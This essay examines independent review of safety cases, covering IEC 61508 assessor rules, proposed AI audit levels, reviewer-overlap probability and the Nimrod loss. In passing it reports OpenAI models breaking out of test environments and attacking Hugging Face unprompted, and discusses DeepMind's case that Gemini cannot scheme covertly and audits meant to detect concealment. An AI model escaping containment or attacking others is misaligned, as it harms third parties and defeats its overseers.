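# Independent scrutiny of safety cases, from technical insiders to campaign groups

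## What a safety case is and why its authors cannot be its only judges

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company or operator that wants to run the system normally owns the case, meaning that it writes the case and is responsible for it afterwards. Safety cases are routine in British nuclear power, rail and defence. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have recently begun to write them too.

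Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that a safety case is an argument about outcomes. Test results and a list of good practices that the developer followed are not enough on their own. The owner has to explain why they make the system safe enough, and until that explanation is convincing, the reader should assume that the system is unsafe. Usually the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator then decides. A safety case covers one system, whereas a safety framework is a company's or state's written rules for all systems, setting out what developers must show about risk, and to whom, before they use a system. The owner also has to justify the framework's thresholds, since meeting a badly chosen threshold proves little.

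### A small example

A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the owner asserts. The evidence is the tests, analyses and records the owner relies on. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough to support the claim.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, illustrates the method with a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The design document specifies which pump the claim covers, and the user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the owner has reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The owner lists known hazards in a hazard log and makes one sub-claim for each. Hawkins gives three hazards but does not specify the evidence. The version below keeps two of those hazards and adds invented evidence.

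| Part | In the pump example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The pump is adequately safe for routine use. |
| Argument | The owner has dealt with each hazard in the log, so the pump as a whole is adequately safe. |
| Sub-claim 1 | The risk of dangerously low blood sugar is as low as reasonably practicable. |
| Evidence for 1 | Dose measurements on 200 pumps; tests in which the pump shuts off after a motor fault. |
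| Sub-claim 2 | The risk of dangerously high blood sugar is as low as reasonably practicable. |
| Evidence for 2 | Tests in which an alarm sounds when the tube blocks; battery records. |
| Defeater | Some patients have had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps, and the hazard log omits allergy. |

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it stands, undermines a claim or a step in the argument. The allergy defeater doesn't challenge either sub-claim. The dose measurements may be perfect and the alarm may always sound, but the top claim no longer follows, because the argument works only if the log is complete. In Hawkins's example, the owner adds allergy to the log and then has to support a new sub-claim about it.

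Some defeaters turn out to be wrong. A critic might object that patients could modify the pump, and the owner might answer with tests showing that they cannot. Hawkins would record that exchange so that later readers can see the doubt and how the owner answered it. If the owner cannot resolve a defeater, the decision-maker must either reject the case or knowingly accept a residual doubt.

### From reactors to AI models

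The method grew out of accidents. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace it to the 1957 fire at Britain's Windscale reactor, after which the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Regulators had previously prescribed how to build things. Now they set goals and left companies to show how they met them, which suits a technology that changes faster than rules do. Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases for frontier AI partly for that flexibility. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial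 and reward) continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among its new processes.

### Why the authors need outside judges

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, which invites confirmation bias. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might destroy the Earth, draws on experimental psychology to explain this bias. People look for evidence that supports their hypothesis and avoid evidence that would undermine it, and a scientist who honestly wants the truth can do both without noticing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the point to AI developers, who may be trying to demonstrate that their systems are safe when they should be finding out whether they are. Overconfidence,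 groupthink and deference to authority can also lead people to judge a system safer than the evidence supports.

The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "riddled with errors" and wrote that it "missed the key dangers". He concluded that a competent case would have saved the aircraft. That is one accident, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found very little research that tests whether the method improves safety at all. They do, however, count confirmation bias among the credible objections to it.

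Outside reviewers help, but less so if they arrive late. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a more sceptical way of building such cases, describes competent external reviewers as a good defence against the bias but notes that they mostly become involved towards the end. Hawkins adds that authors who leave all the doubting to reviewers stop questioning the case themselves. In his method, authors must look for challenges at every step, and people who did not help write the case also review it.

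Commercial pressure would remain even if every author were free of bias. In September 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* in The New York Times reported that two employees had e-mailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, among others. OpenAI responded that it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. The episode bears only indirectly on review, because the warnings concerned security during testing and there was no safety case to examine. It does show that a deadline can override an internal warning when nobody outside the company knows about it.

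David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and complained that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI has since conceded that caution puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company paused work on its most capable models in September and cited this disadvantage as a reason for common standards across the industry. Similar pressure can exist without a profit motive. The physicists who vouched for the Large Hadron Collider had nothing to sell, but a less than confident verdict might have delayed or stopped their project.

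The third reason for outside review is that authors can check everything they thought of and still miss something important. Drawing on long experience with safety-critical software, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has come from software failing to meet its specification. The software-related accidents came from flawed requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

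In a published AI safety case, Google DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. It argued that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and have a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed the model lacked the required abilities. The company based the stealth requirement on the premise that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to do so.

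Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining the case. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), challenges its premise with two incidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people with privileged access made mistakes without hiding anything, and ordinary controls failed to stop them.

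These were accidents, whereas the case concerned deliberate sabotage. That difference narrows the objection but doesn't remove it, because a saboteur with the same access could have done the same damage. The reviewers, who had knowledge from other industries and no stake in the conclusion, needed no secret data to raise the point.

### Facts and values

The disagreements so far have been about facts, such as whether the pump will fail or whether an AI needs stealth to do great damage. Evidence can in principle settle them. People can also disagree about which harms count, how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. These are disagreements about values, and they can remain even when everyone agrees on the facts.

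Two reviewers of the pump could accept every test, agree that it will kill about one user in 100,000 each year, and still disagree about whether to approve it. The first compares these deaths with those caused by errors in manual injection, and approves. The second points out that the deaths will fall mainly on patients who live alone, and would approve only a more expensive model with a remote alarm. Testing another thousand pumps would not settle this, because the reviewers disagree about what patients who live alone are owed, and at what price.

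In frontier AI, too, numbers can make a value judgement look like engineering. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which unacceptable risk means a probability of at least one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A technical reviewer can examine whether the evidence puts a model below that threshold, but technical expertise can't settle whether the threshold should be 1,000 deaths or 100, or whether it should also count lost livelihoods.

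Technical bodies set such limits all the time, but their right to do so comes from law and public process. Bloomfield and Rushby call the tolerability of risk (the judgement that people may run a risk for its benefits, under stated conditions) a "social and political issue". They trace the published approach of Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, to a public inquiry into nuclear safety. They also note that tolerance varies widely for no engineering reason. People seem to accept death on the roads more readily than death in the air, and they demand far more of driverless cars than of human drivers.

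In practice, facts and values are mixed together. "As low as reasonably practicable" contains a judgement about how much money is worth spending to save a life. The DeepMind review found that the case never defined "severe harm". Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that, as long as society has no consensus, the developer must at least state the scale of harm it has in mind. They set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The CrowdStrike failure counts as severe by that measure, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Knight Capital's $460 million loss does not, so one of the reviewers' two counter-examples depends on their choice of threshold. Technical reviewers can expose a hidden value judgement in this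 way, but their threshold has no more authority than the developer's.

Companies have usually chosen which harms to consider before any reviewer arrives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that an internal group at OpenAI approves the company's threat models, which describe how severe harm might come about. Outside experts inform those models but do not validate the final versions. A critic concerned about a harm the models leave out can therefore find every test sound and still reject the safety case. Such a critic may need to build a counter-case, a structured argument for the opposite conclusion, because a list of technical corrections would not address the objection.

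### Three ways for AI assurance to fail

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI assurance, the work of justifying confidence in a system, can address the wrong risks. They thought the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit focused too narrowly on malicious users of hypothetical future systems. Mass unemployment, mediocre information and small harms repeated on a vast scale can all happen without a malicious user. So did the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out without being instructed to.

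Assurance can also use techniques too weak for the risks it does address. Critical systems may need failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) give very low confidence by comparison. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test.

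Assurance can fail to communicate its claims to the public and other stakeholders. People who deploy a system need to know why it is safe and under what conditions, but a full safety case is often too long to serve that purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to provide a short statement of the reasons and limits.

Technical experts are the natural people to catch weak techniques. They are less well placed to judge whether a case covers the risks that worry other people, or whether those people can follow it. In September 2026 executives of six technology companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. An auditor is only one of the possible reviewers:

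- colleagues in the owner's organisation who did not write the case
- assessors whom the owner hires
- regulators and government institutes
- outside technical experts, from universities or non-profit organisations
- mixed panels, which seat insiders and critics together
- campaign groups, which press for a public outcome, and members of the public who would bear the risk

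## Choosing reviewers: how independent, and in what respect

A reviewer can be independent in one respect but not in another. An assessor may work for a separate company and still rely on the owner for next year's income. A professor may have no ties to the owner but overlook the same things as the owner's engineers because they trained together. Anyone choosing reviewers for a safety case therefore has to compare them in several respects.

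### What a reviewer can be independent of

Technical independence means that reviewers use their own methods and form their own view of what could go wrong. If a reviewer repeats the dose tests on the insulin pump with the maker's equipment and then works through the maker's hazard log, they may catch a wrong measurement but will probably not notice that the log omits allergy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies set their own measures and criteria, rather than only confirm that a company has applied its own. Its authors come from more than 20 organisations, some of which, such as METR and Apollo Research, test AI models themselves and could gain work from the proposals.

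Organisational independence means that the reviewers answer to managers who did not produce the case. Colleagues from another department are partly independent, but they and the people who wrote the case still report to the same person at some level, often an executive who wants the product to launch.

Financial independence depends less on whether the owner pays for this review than on whether the reviewer hopes to win the owner's next contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, earn their revenue from a range of clients, and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry.

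Who appoints the reviewer is a separate matter from who pays. An owner who makes the appointment can shop around for a lenient reviewer. If a regulator chose the reviewer and billed the owner, the reviewer would have little reason to please the owner.

Reviewers also differ in whether they may publish. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually grant access to private information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. If owners can block publication, readers who see only favourable reviews cannot tell whether unfavourable ones were withheld.

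The last respect is values, and independence is the wrong word for it because reviewers can be free of the owner's control and still agree with the owner about which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. A retired engineer who takes no fee and may publish anything could sincerely believe, as the owner does, that a safety case should not cover lost jobs. To get a reviewer who disagrees about that, the organiser has to look specifically for someone who holds a different view.

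The table shows how the main types of reviewer usually compare. A contract or a law can change any entry.

| Reviewer | Technical | Organisational | Financial | Appointed by | Free to publish? | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house colleagues | Low: same tools and training | Separate team, same top management | None | Owner | No | Close to the owner's |
| Hired assessors | Moderate: own checklists, owner's evidence | Separate company | Weak: hope of repeat work | Owner | If the contract allows | Often close to the owner's |
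| Regulators and government institutes | High if they have their own specialists | Separate | Strong | Government | Within legal limits | Set largely by law and policy |
| Outside technical experts | High | Separate | Varies | Owner, or themselves | Often, apart from confidential material | Vary |
| Mixed panels | Several approaches at once | Partly separate | Varies by member | Whoever convenes the panel | Depends on the panel's terms | Different by design |
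| Campaign groups | High, though often with less expertise | Separate | Strong: other funders | Themselves | Yes | Openly different |

Campaign groups do best on most of these measures, but few organisers would ask a campaign group alone to check a motor's failure rate. The table leaves out competence and access, which independence often reduces.

### The rule in IEC 61508

Engineers already have a rule that ties reviewers' independence to risk, in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. A typical system of this kind is the sensor, controller and valve that shut down a chemical reactor when its pressure rises too far.

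Each such safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which rises with the amount of risk the function has to remove. A function that acts only in an emergency must fail less than one time in 10 when needed at SIL 1, and less than one time in 10,000 at SIL 4. Before anyone is exposed to the hazard, an assessor investigates whether the system achieves the required safety and recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. How independent the assessor must be depends on the SIL.

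| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Enough | Enough in simpler cases | Not enough | Not enough |
| Independent department | Above the minimum | Needed in harder cases | Enough in simpler cases | Not enough |
| Independent organisation | Above the minimum | Above the minimum | Needed in harder cases | Needed |

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), guidance for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, defines independence for a person, a department and an organisation. An independent person has no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation, or third party, is also separate in its management and other resources.

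IEC's draft standard (1997) lists factors that make a case harder: little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a new design or technology, and a lack of standardised features. Nearly all of these would apply to a frontier model. If no industry standard settles the choice, the owner must explain it in writing. When a system has several safety functions, the one with the highest SIL determines how independent the assessor must be.

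The pattern has stayed the same through several versions of the rule, but how binding it is has changed. In the 1997 draft the levels were "highly recommended", and an owner could use a less independent assessor after recording a reason. In the 2010 edition, quoted on Yokogawa's page *Functional Safety Assessments*, the entries mean "minimum required" and "insufficient". Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems and sells such assessments, adds that the stricter option is preferable at SIL 2 and SIL 3. That simplifies the rule, since the choice depends on how hard the case is. Sammarco and Fries give the same pattern for mining equipment, where the scale stops at SIL 3.

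The table above covers the design and building of the safety system. For most other stages, including the hazard analysis at the start, the 1997 draft has a second table based on how many people a failure could hurt. An independent person is enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury. The minimum is an independent person or department if one person could die, an independent department or organisation if several could, and an independent organisation if very many could. Independence matters in the hazard analysis because later tests will not reveal a hazard that nobody listed. The 61508 Association's industry guidance, *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), cites a paper by Britain's Health and Safety Executive on why control systems fail, which attributes almost half of the serious incidents to errors in specification.

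A note in the 1997 draft allows a company to use its own staff as an "independent organisation" if they form a skilled body with separate management and resources. An assessor at SIL 4 can therefore come from the owner's corporate group. Nuclear operators, for example, have in-house peer reviewers, but a small firm may have to hire an outsider to find even one independent person. The draft's clause on assessment sets a minimum for organisational independence but has no rule on who pays the assessor or whether anyone outside sees the report.

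The level of independence also doesn't determine how much the assessor examines. Under the draft, assessors have the right to access everyone involved and all relevant information and equipment. In practice, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, one or two people typically prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on the visit and interviews, and check a selection of the main documents. An assessor from a separate company may therefore know the system much less well than an in-house colleague.

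The table may change in the new edition. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the new edition, has a binding annex with separate tables for verification (checking the output of each stage), validation (checking the finished system against its requirements), and audit and assessment.

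### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for AI audits called AI Assurance Levels. Its first three levels differ in how much the auditor can see, which the IEC rule does not cover. At level 1, auditors have "black-box" access, meaning they send prompts to the model and study the answers. At level 2 they see part of the model's internals, and at level 3 they see all of them. Level 4 adds ways to check that the company is telling the truth about its models and computers.

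| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Partial view of internals; full safety cases; staff interviews; sample logs | All models; any system, process or decision | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections |
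| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
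| Can miss | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or hardware | Completely new methods of evasion |
| Payment and independence | Owner may pay; auditor discloses conflicts of interest | Owner may pay; cooling-off periods and varied revenue | Someone other than the owner must pay | Several independently selected teams; government probably involved |

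Brundage and colleagues give the cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at level 1. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-year, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

The levels differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Suppose a safety case depends on the claim that a company has trained no other model as powerful as the one under review. At level 1 the auditors accept the company's word. At level 2 they can compare the claim with records of how the company allocated its computing power, but they assume nobody has falsified them. At level 3 they monitor the computers continuously and would notice a large secret training run, provided that the monitoring works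 and at least one auditor is honest and competent. At level 4 they check the hardware itself and protect the logs with cryptography, so that even a determined liar would struggle to hide a small run.

An audit's level also limits how far its findings extend beyond the system examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one system can give a misleading picture of the company. The auditors may examine a well-behaved public product while a riskier model runs inside the company, or they may test a configuration that the developer changes a week later. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing, so a level 1 audit of a product that OpenAI had already released would not have covered them.

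The scale measures depth of access and resistance to deception, with some financial safeguards added, but not differences in values. At every level the auditors consider the same four risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They judge the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. A level 4 audit might prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company had kept within its own risk limit, but it would not show where the limit should be. Critics of the limit would still gain facts they could trust, which they often lack now.

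### Why similar reviewers miss the same flaws

If an organiser has money for only two reviewers, the two best may not make the best pair, because they may miss the same problems. Simple probability shows why this overlap matters, and Bev Littlewood, Peter Popov, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues used the same reasoning in 2000 to study how much software engineers gain by combining different ways of finding faults.

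Take a particular flaw, *x*, in a safety case. Reviewer A misses it with probability *a(x)* and reviewer B with probability *b(x)*. Assume that, once we know which flaw it is, A's success or failure tells us nothing more about B's. Both then miss the flaw with probability *a(x)* × *b(x)*. To find how often the pair misses a typical flaw, take the average of that product over all the flaws that such cases contain. Writing E for an average, we get E[*ab*]. The covariance of *a* and *b* is by definition E[*ab*] − E[*a*]E[*b*], so:

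P(both miss) = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The term E[*a*]E[*b*] is the product of the reviewers' average miss rates, and the covariance corrects it. The covariance is positive if the flaws that A finds difficult are mostly difficult for B too, and negative if they are mostly easy for B. If the reviewers are alike, *a* and *b* are the same, and the covariance becomes the variance of *a*, which can never be negative. Two reviewers of the same kind therefore never do better than simple multiplication predicts, and they do worse whenever some flaws are harder for them than others.

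In an invented example, half the flaws in a set of safety cases are technical, such as a badly designed dose test, and the other half are flaws of scope, such as a hazard log that omits allergy. An insider misses 10% of the technical flaws and 90% of the scope flaws. An outsider misses 95% of the technical flaws but only 30% of the scope flaws.

| | Insider misses | Outsider misses | Two insiders both miss | Insider and outsider both miss |
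|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical flaws | 10% | 95% | 1% | 9.5% |
| Scope flaws | 90% | 30% | 81% | 27% |
| All flaws | 50% | 62.5% | 41% | 18.25% |

An insider misses half of all flaws on average. Multiplying the miss rates of two insiders gives 25%, but the covariance adds 16 percentage points, so together they miss 41%, because the second mostly finds flaws that the first has already found. An outsider misses more flaws on average than an insider does. Yet an insider and an outsider together miss only about 18%, because the product of their average miss rates is just over 31% and the covariance lowers it by 13 points. The organiser would need ten insiders to do as well with insiders alone. Two outsiders together would miss about 50%.

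With these numbers, even an outsider who caught one scope flaw in five and 5% of the technical ones would be a slightly better second reviewer than another insider. The choice depends more on the mix of flaws than on how good the outsider is at finding scope flaws. If more than about 86% of the flaws were technical, a second insider would be the better choice. An organiser should also weigh flaws by the harm they could do, since ten trivial errors in a test report may matter less than one missing hazard.

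The formula depends on the reviewers' misses being independent for any given flaw, and organisers can easily undermine that independence. A reviewer who reads the other's clean verdict before starting may look less hard. Each should therefore write down their findings before they confer.

Reviewers' access to information also limits what they can find. Suppose one flaw in five leaves no trace in the owner's file, and both reviewers rely on that file. They will both miss those flaws, however different their training. Together, the insider and outsider would then miss about 35% of all flaws, nearly double the earlier figure, and two insiders would miss about 53%. Better access would help either pair.

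Nobody knows the true miss rates. An organiser could estimate them by planting known flaws in a trial safety case, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The model also ignores false alarms, which take time to check and can make an owner less willing to listen. It counts only flaws that people would recognise once someone pointed them out, so it leaves out the dispute over the pump's remote alarm, in which neither reviewer had missed anything.

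### What independence costs

Reviewers who are further from a project often know less about it. The 61508 Association advises that assessors need enough experience of the specific work to judge how much a fault matters and to see what is missing. It warns that the most serious failures tend to be in areas nobody has addressed, and that people working outside their experience are often unaware of what they do not know. This applies to insiders too, since a motor engineer may not realise how little he knows about patients who live alone.

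For a new technology, the most competent reviewers may not be financially independent. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers or have recently left them, and a strict cooling-off period would exclude them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialist subcontractors or form a consortium. That would fill gaps in knowledge, but the lead auditor would have to check each added firm for its own ties to the owner.

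Access is harder to arrange for outsiders because developers fear leaks, sometimes reasonably. A stolen model would run without the developer's safeguards, and an auditor who works for several companies could carry secrets from one to another. Brundage and colleagues recommend measures already used in other industries, such as monitored computers, work on the developer's premises and non-disclosure agreements. A non-disclosure agreement often gives reviewers deeper access but reduces their independence by limiting what they can say. Software that lets an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets could ease this conflict. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried its version with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

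If no single reviewer can have both access to the confidential evidence and freedom to publish, an organiser can appoint two. One signs the confidentiality agreement and examines that evidence, while the other works only from published material and can speak freely. The invented example suggests this might work because the two would have different blind spots. But the second reviewer cannot check the confidential evidence, and the first may not be free to explain any doubts about it.

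Outside review also takes time. Google DeepMind's six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on one safety case. Brundage and colleagues point out that a change to an AI system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. A slow, thorough review may therefore be out of date by the time it is finished. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. Thorough reviews would cover the parts of a company that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, while automated monitoring would track changes to the model.

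The 61508 Association notes that the assessment takes the same amount of work whenever it happens, so an owner who delays it saves no time and receives the findings too late to avoid redoing work. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), by a consultant at a company that sells assessments, describes owners who discover late in a project that their assessors are not independent enough. By then the assessors may already be part of the delivery team, and the reporting lines are hard to change. Owners can avoid this by settling the level of independence in the safety plan before the work starts.

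A reviewer who joins early and stays for years will know the system better, but will also get to know the people who built it. The 61508 Association tells assessors that, if a team becomes defensive, they may need to be "less critical, and more understanding and helpful". This is sensible advice for keeping people talking, but over several years it could weaken the independence that the owner is paying for. Brundage and colleagues therefore add an oversight body at level 3, where the lead auditor stays for several years. This body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

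## Review by in-house peers and hired assessors

The first independent check on a safety case usually comes from people whom the owner employs or hires. They are less independent than a regulator or a university expert, but they see more of the evidence, and earlier.

### How the British nuclear industry reviews its own cases

The industry's good-practice guide is *Peer Review of Safety Cases*, which the Safety Directors' Forum's *SDF Publications* lists in its fifth issue, dated March 2022. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts that operators will organise independent challenge in different ways, but expects each to show how it satisfied itself that its approach is appropriate.

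The guide describes five barriers against a bad safety case. They give little more protection than one if a peer reviewer trusts the colleague who checked the calculations and a committee then trusts the peer reviewer. The procedure for peer reviewers is probably meant to prevent this.

Under the guide, the reviewer starts from the premise that the activity is not safe, so an omission counts against the safety case. A reviewer who only looks for mistakes in the insulin pump's safety case will find nothing wrong with a hazard log that omits allergy, because the log contains no false statement about it. A reviewer who believes the pump is dangerous until the owner shows otherwise still has no reason to think that patients won't react to its materials.

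Next, before reading the case, the reviewer lists the hazards it ought to cover. Anyone who reads the owner's hazard log first will find it hard to think of others, because the log looks complete and supplies the categories. The reviewer then compares the list with the log and asks about every difference. This takes little effort and helps find hazards the case leaves out, which insiders tend to miss. But it can only catch hazards the reviewer thinks of. A motor engineer may never write down "allergy", so it helps to ask a nurse or a patient for a list as well.

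The reviewer then reads the case and grades each comment by importance. In the pump example, the missing allergy hazard would rank near the top and a wrong date in the battery records near the bottom. Without grades, an author can answer 40 trivial comments, leave the serious one for later and report that the review is 98% complete.

The reviewer records the comments and makes sure the author addresses each one. An author's reply shouldn't be enough to close a comment, because it can miss the point. Either the reviewer has to be satisfied with the reply, or a named decision-maker has to accept the remaining doubt.

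### Four rules for staying independent

Reviewers and authors in the same company mix at work and often share a career ladder, so the guide has several rules for keeping their roles separate. One is that reviewers do not draft text for the authors, because they would then be judging their own work. Doing so can be tempting, especially near a deadline, when a reviewer knows which paragraph is weak and could fix it quickly. Reviewers can explain what is wrong and what evidence would resolve it, but they leave the writing to the owner.

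Another rule is that the reviewer ends by saying they do "not object" to the case, rather than that they "accept" it. This keeps responsibility for the conclusion with the operator. Acceptance would shift part of it to the reviewer, and the operator could later cite that acceptance as a reason for having gone ahead. Someone who has read nothing can also truthfully say they do not object, so the organiser needs the written comments to guard against laziness.

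The guide also calls for separating the reviewer from whoever pays for the review. If the manager who wants the pump on sale by June also renews the reviewer's contract, every serious comment could put that renewal at risk. Having a safety director handle the appointment, fee and complaints removes much of that pressure, though the director may also face pressure from a boss.

Reviewers should also ignore remarks such as "the regulator has no concerns". Even if the remark is true, the regulator may have looked at another part of the case, or may have no concerns yet because its staff are waiting for the peer review. A reviewer who checks less carefully after hearing it removes a safeguard, and the regulator may later do the same on hearing that the peer reviewer did not object.

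### The independent safety assessor

British defence and engineering projects often hire an independent safety assessor, or ISA, to judge a safety case from outside the team. *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), by the ISA Working Group, which four British professional bodies support, sets out how the assessor should plan the work. Assessors must first understand the system and its setting well enough to judge their own competence. They bring in specialists to fill any gaps, and they should not write the plan if they aren't competent to do so.

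The assessor then decides how many strands of the argument to examine (coverage) and how far down each chain of argument and evidence to go (depth). Both should increase with the risk, which depends on the worst harm the system could do and on how likely the case is to contain serious errors.

The owner's claimed risk should not determine how closely the assessor examines the case, because that claim is part of what is being assessed. Suppose the pump's owner claims that the pump will kill one user in a million each year. If the assessor does only a quick review because of that figure, and the figure is wrong because of a gross error in the case, the review will probably miss the error.

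Authors make mistakes through unfamiliarity when they have never written a safety case for a particular kind of system, and through complacency when they have written many. If a developer's past cases were weak, its next one is more likely to be weak too.

The owner may comment on the assessor's reports before they are final but may not veto them or demand changes. The plan should let the assessor raise a serious concern with someone more senior than their usual contacts. Reading drafts can inform the assessment, but the assessment applies to the final version. Otherwise, an owner could get a favourable opinion on a draft and then change the text.

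The main weakness of these reviews is lack of time. The working group concedes that assessors may have little of it, and that the owner may hear bad news when hardly any remains for changing the system. It asks assessors to respect the client's critical dates and keep safety the top priority, but does not say what to do when they cannot do both. Contracts can also add pressure at the start. One British defence contract on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement site, requires the assessor to get the customer's safety manager to accept an interim plan within four weeks of the award. However, the same contract gives the assessor a broad remit, which includes judging whether the project's safety targets are appropriate.

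### Nimrod: a case with an independent adviser

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand Province. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, describes its last minutes. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received two warnings almost at once, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist further back. They sent a Mayday and turned for Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

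Engineers had fitted a hot-air duct to the Nimrod in about 1969, added to the duct in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. These changes created a danger that fuel could come into contact with pipes at 400 degrees. A duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way.

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), criticised all three. According to its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left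 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately hid from its customer how many hazards remained open. The customer's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable".

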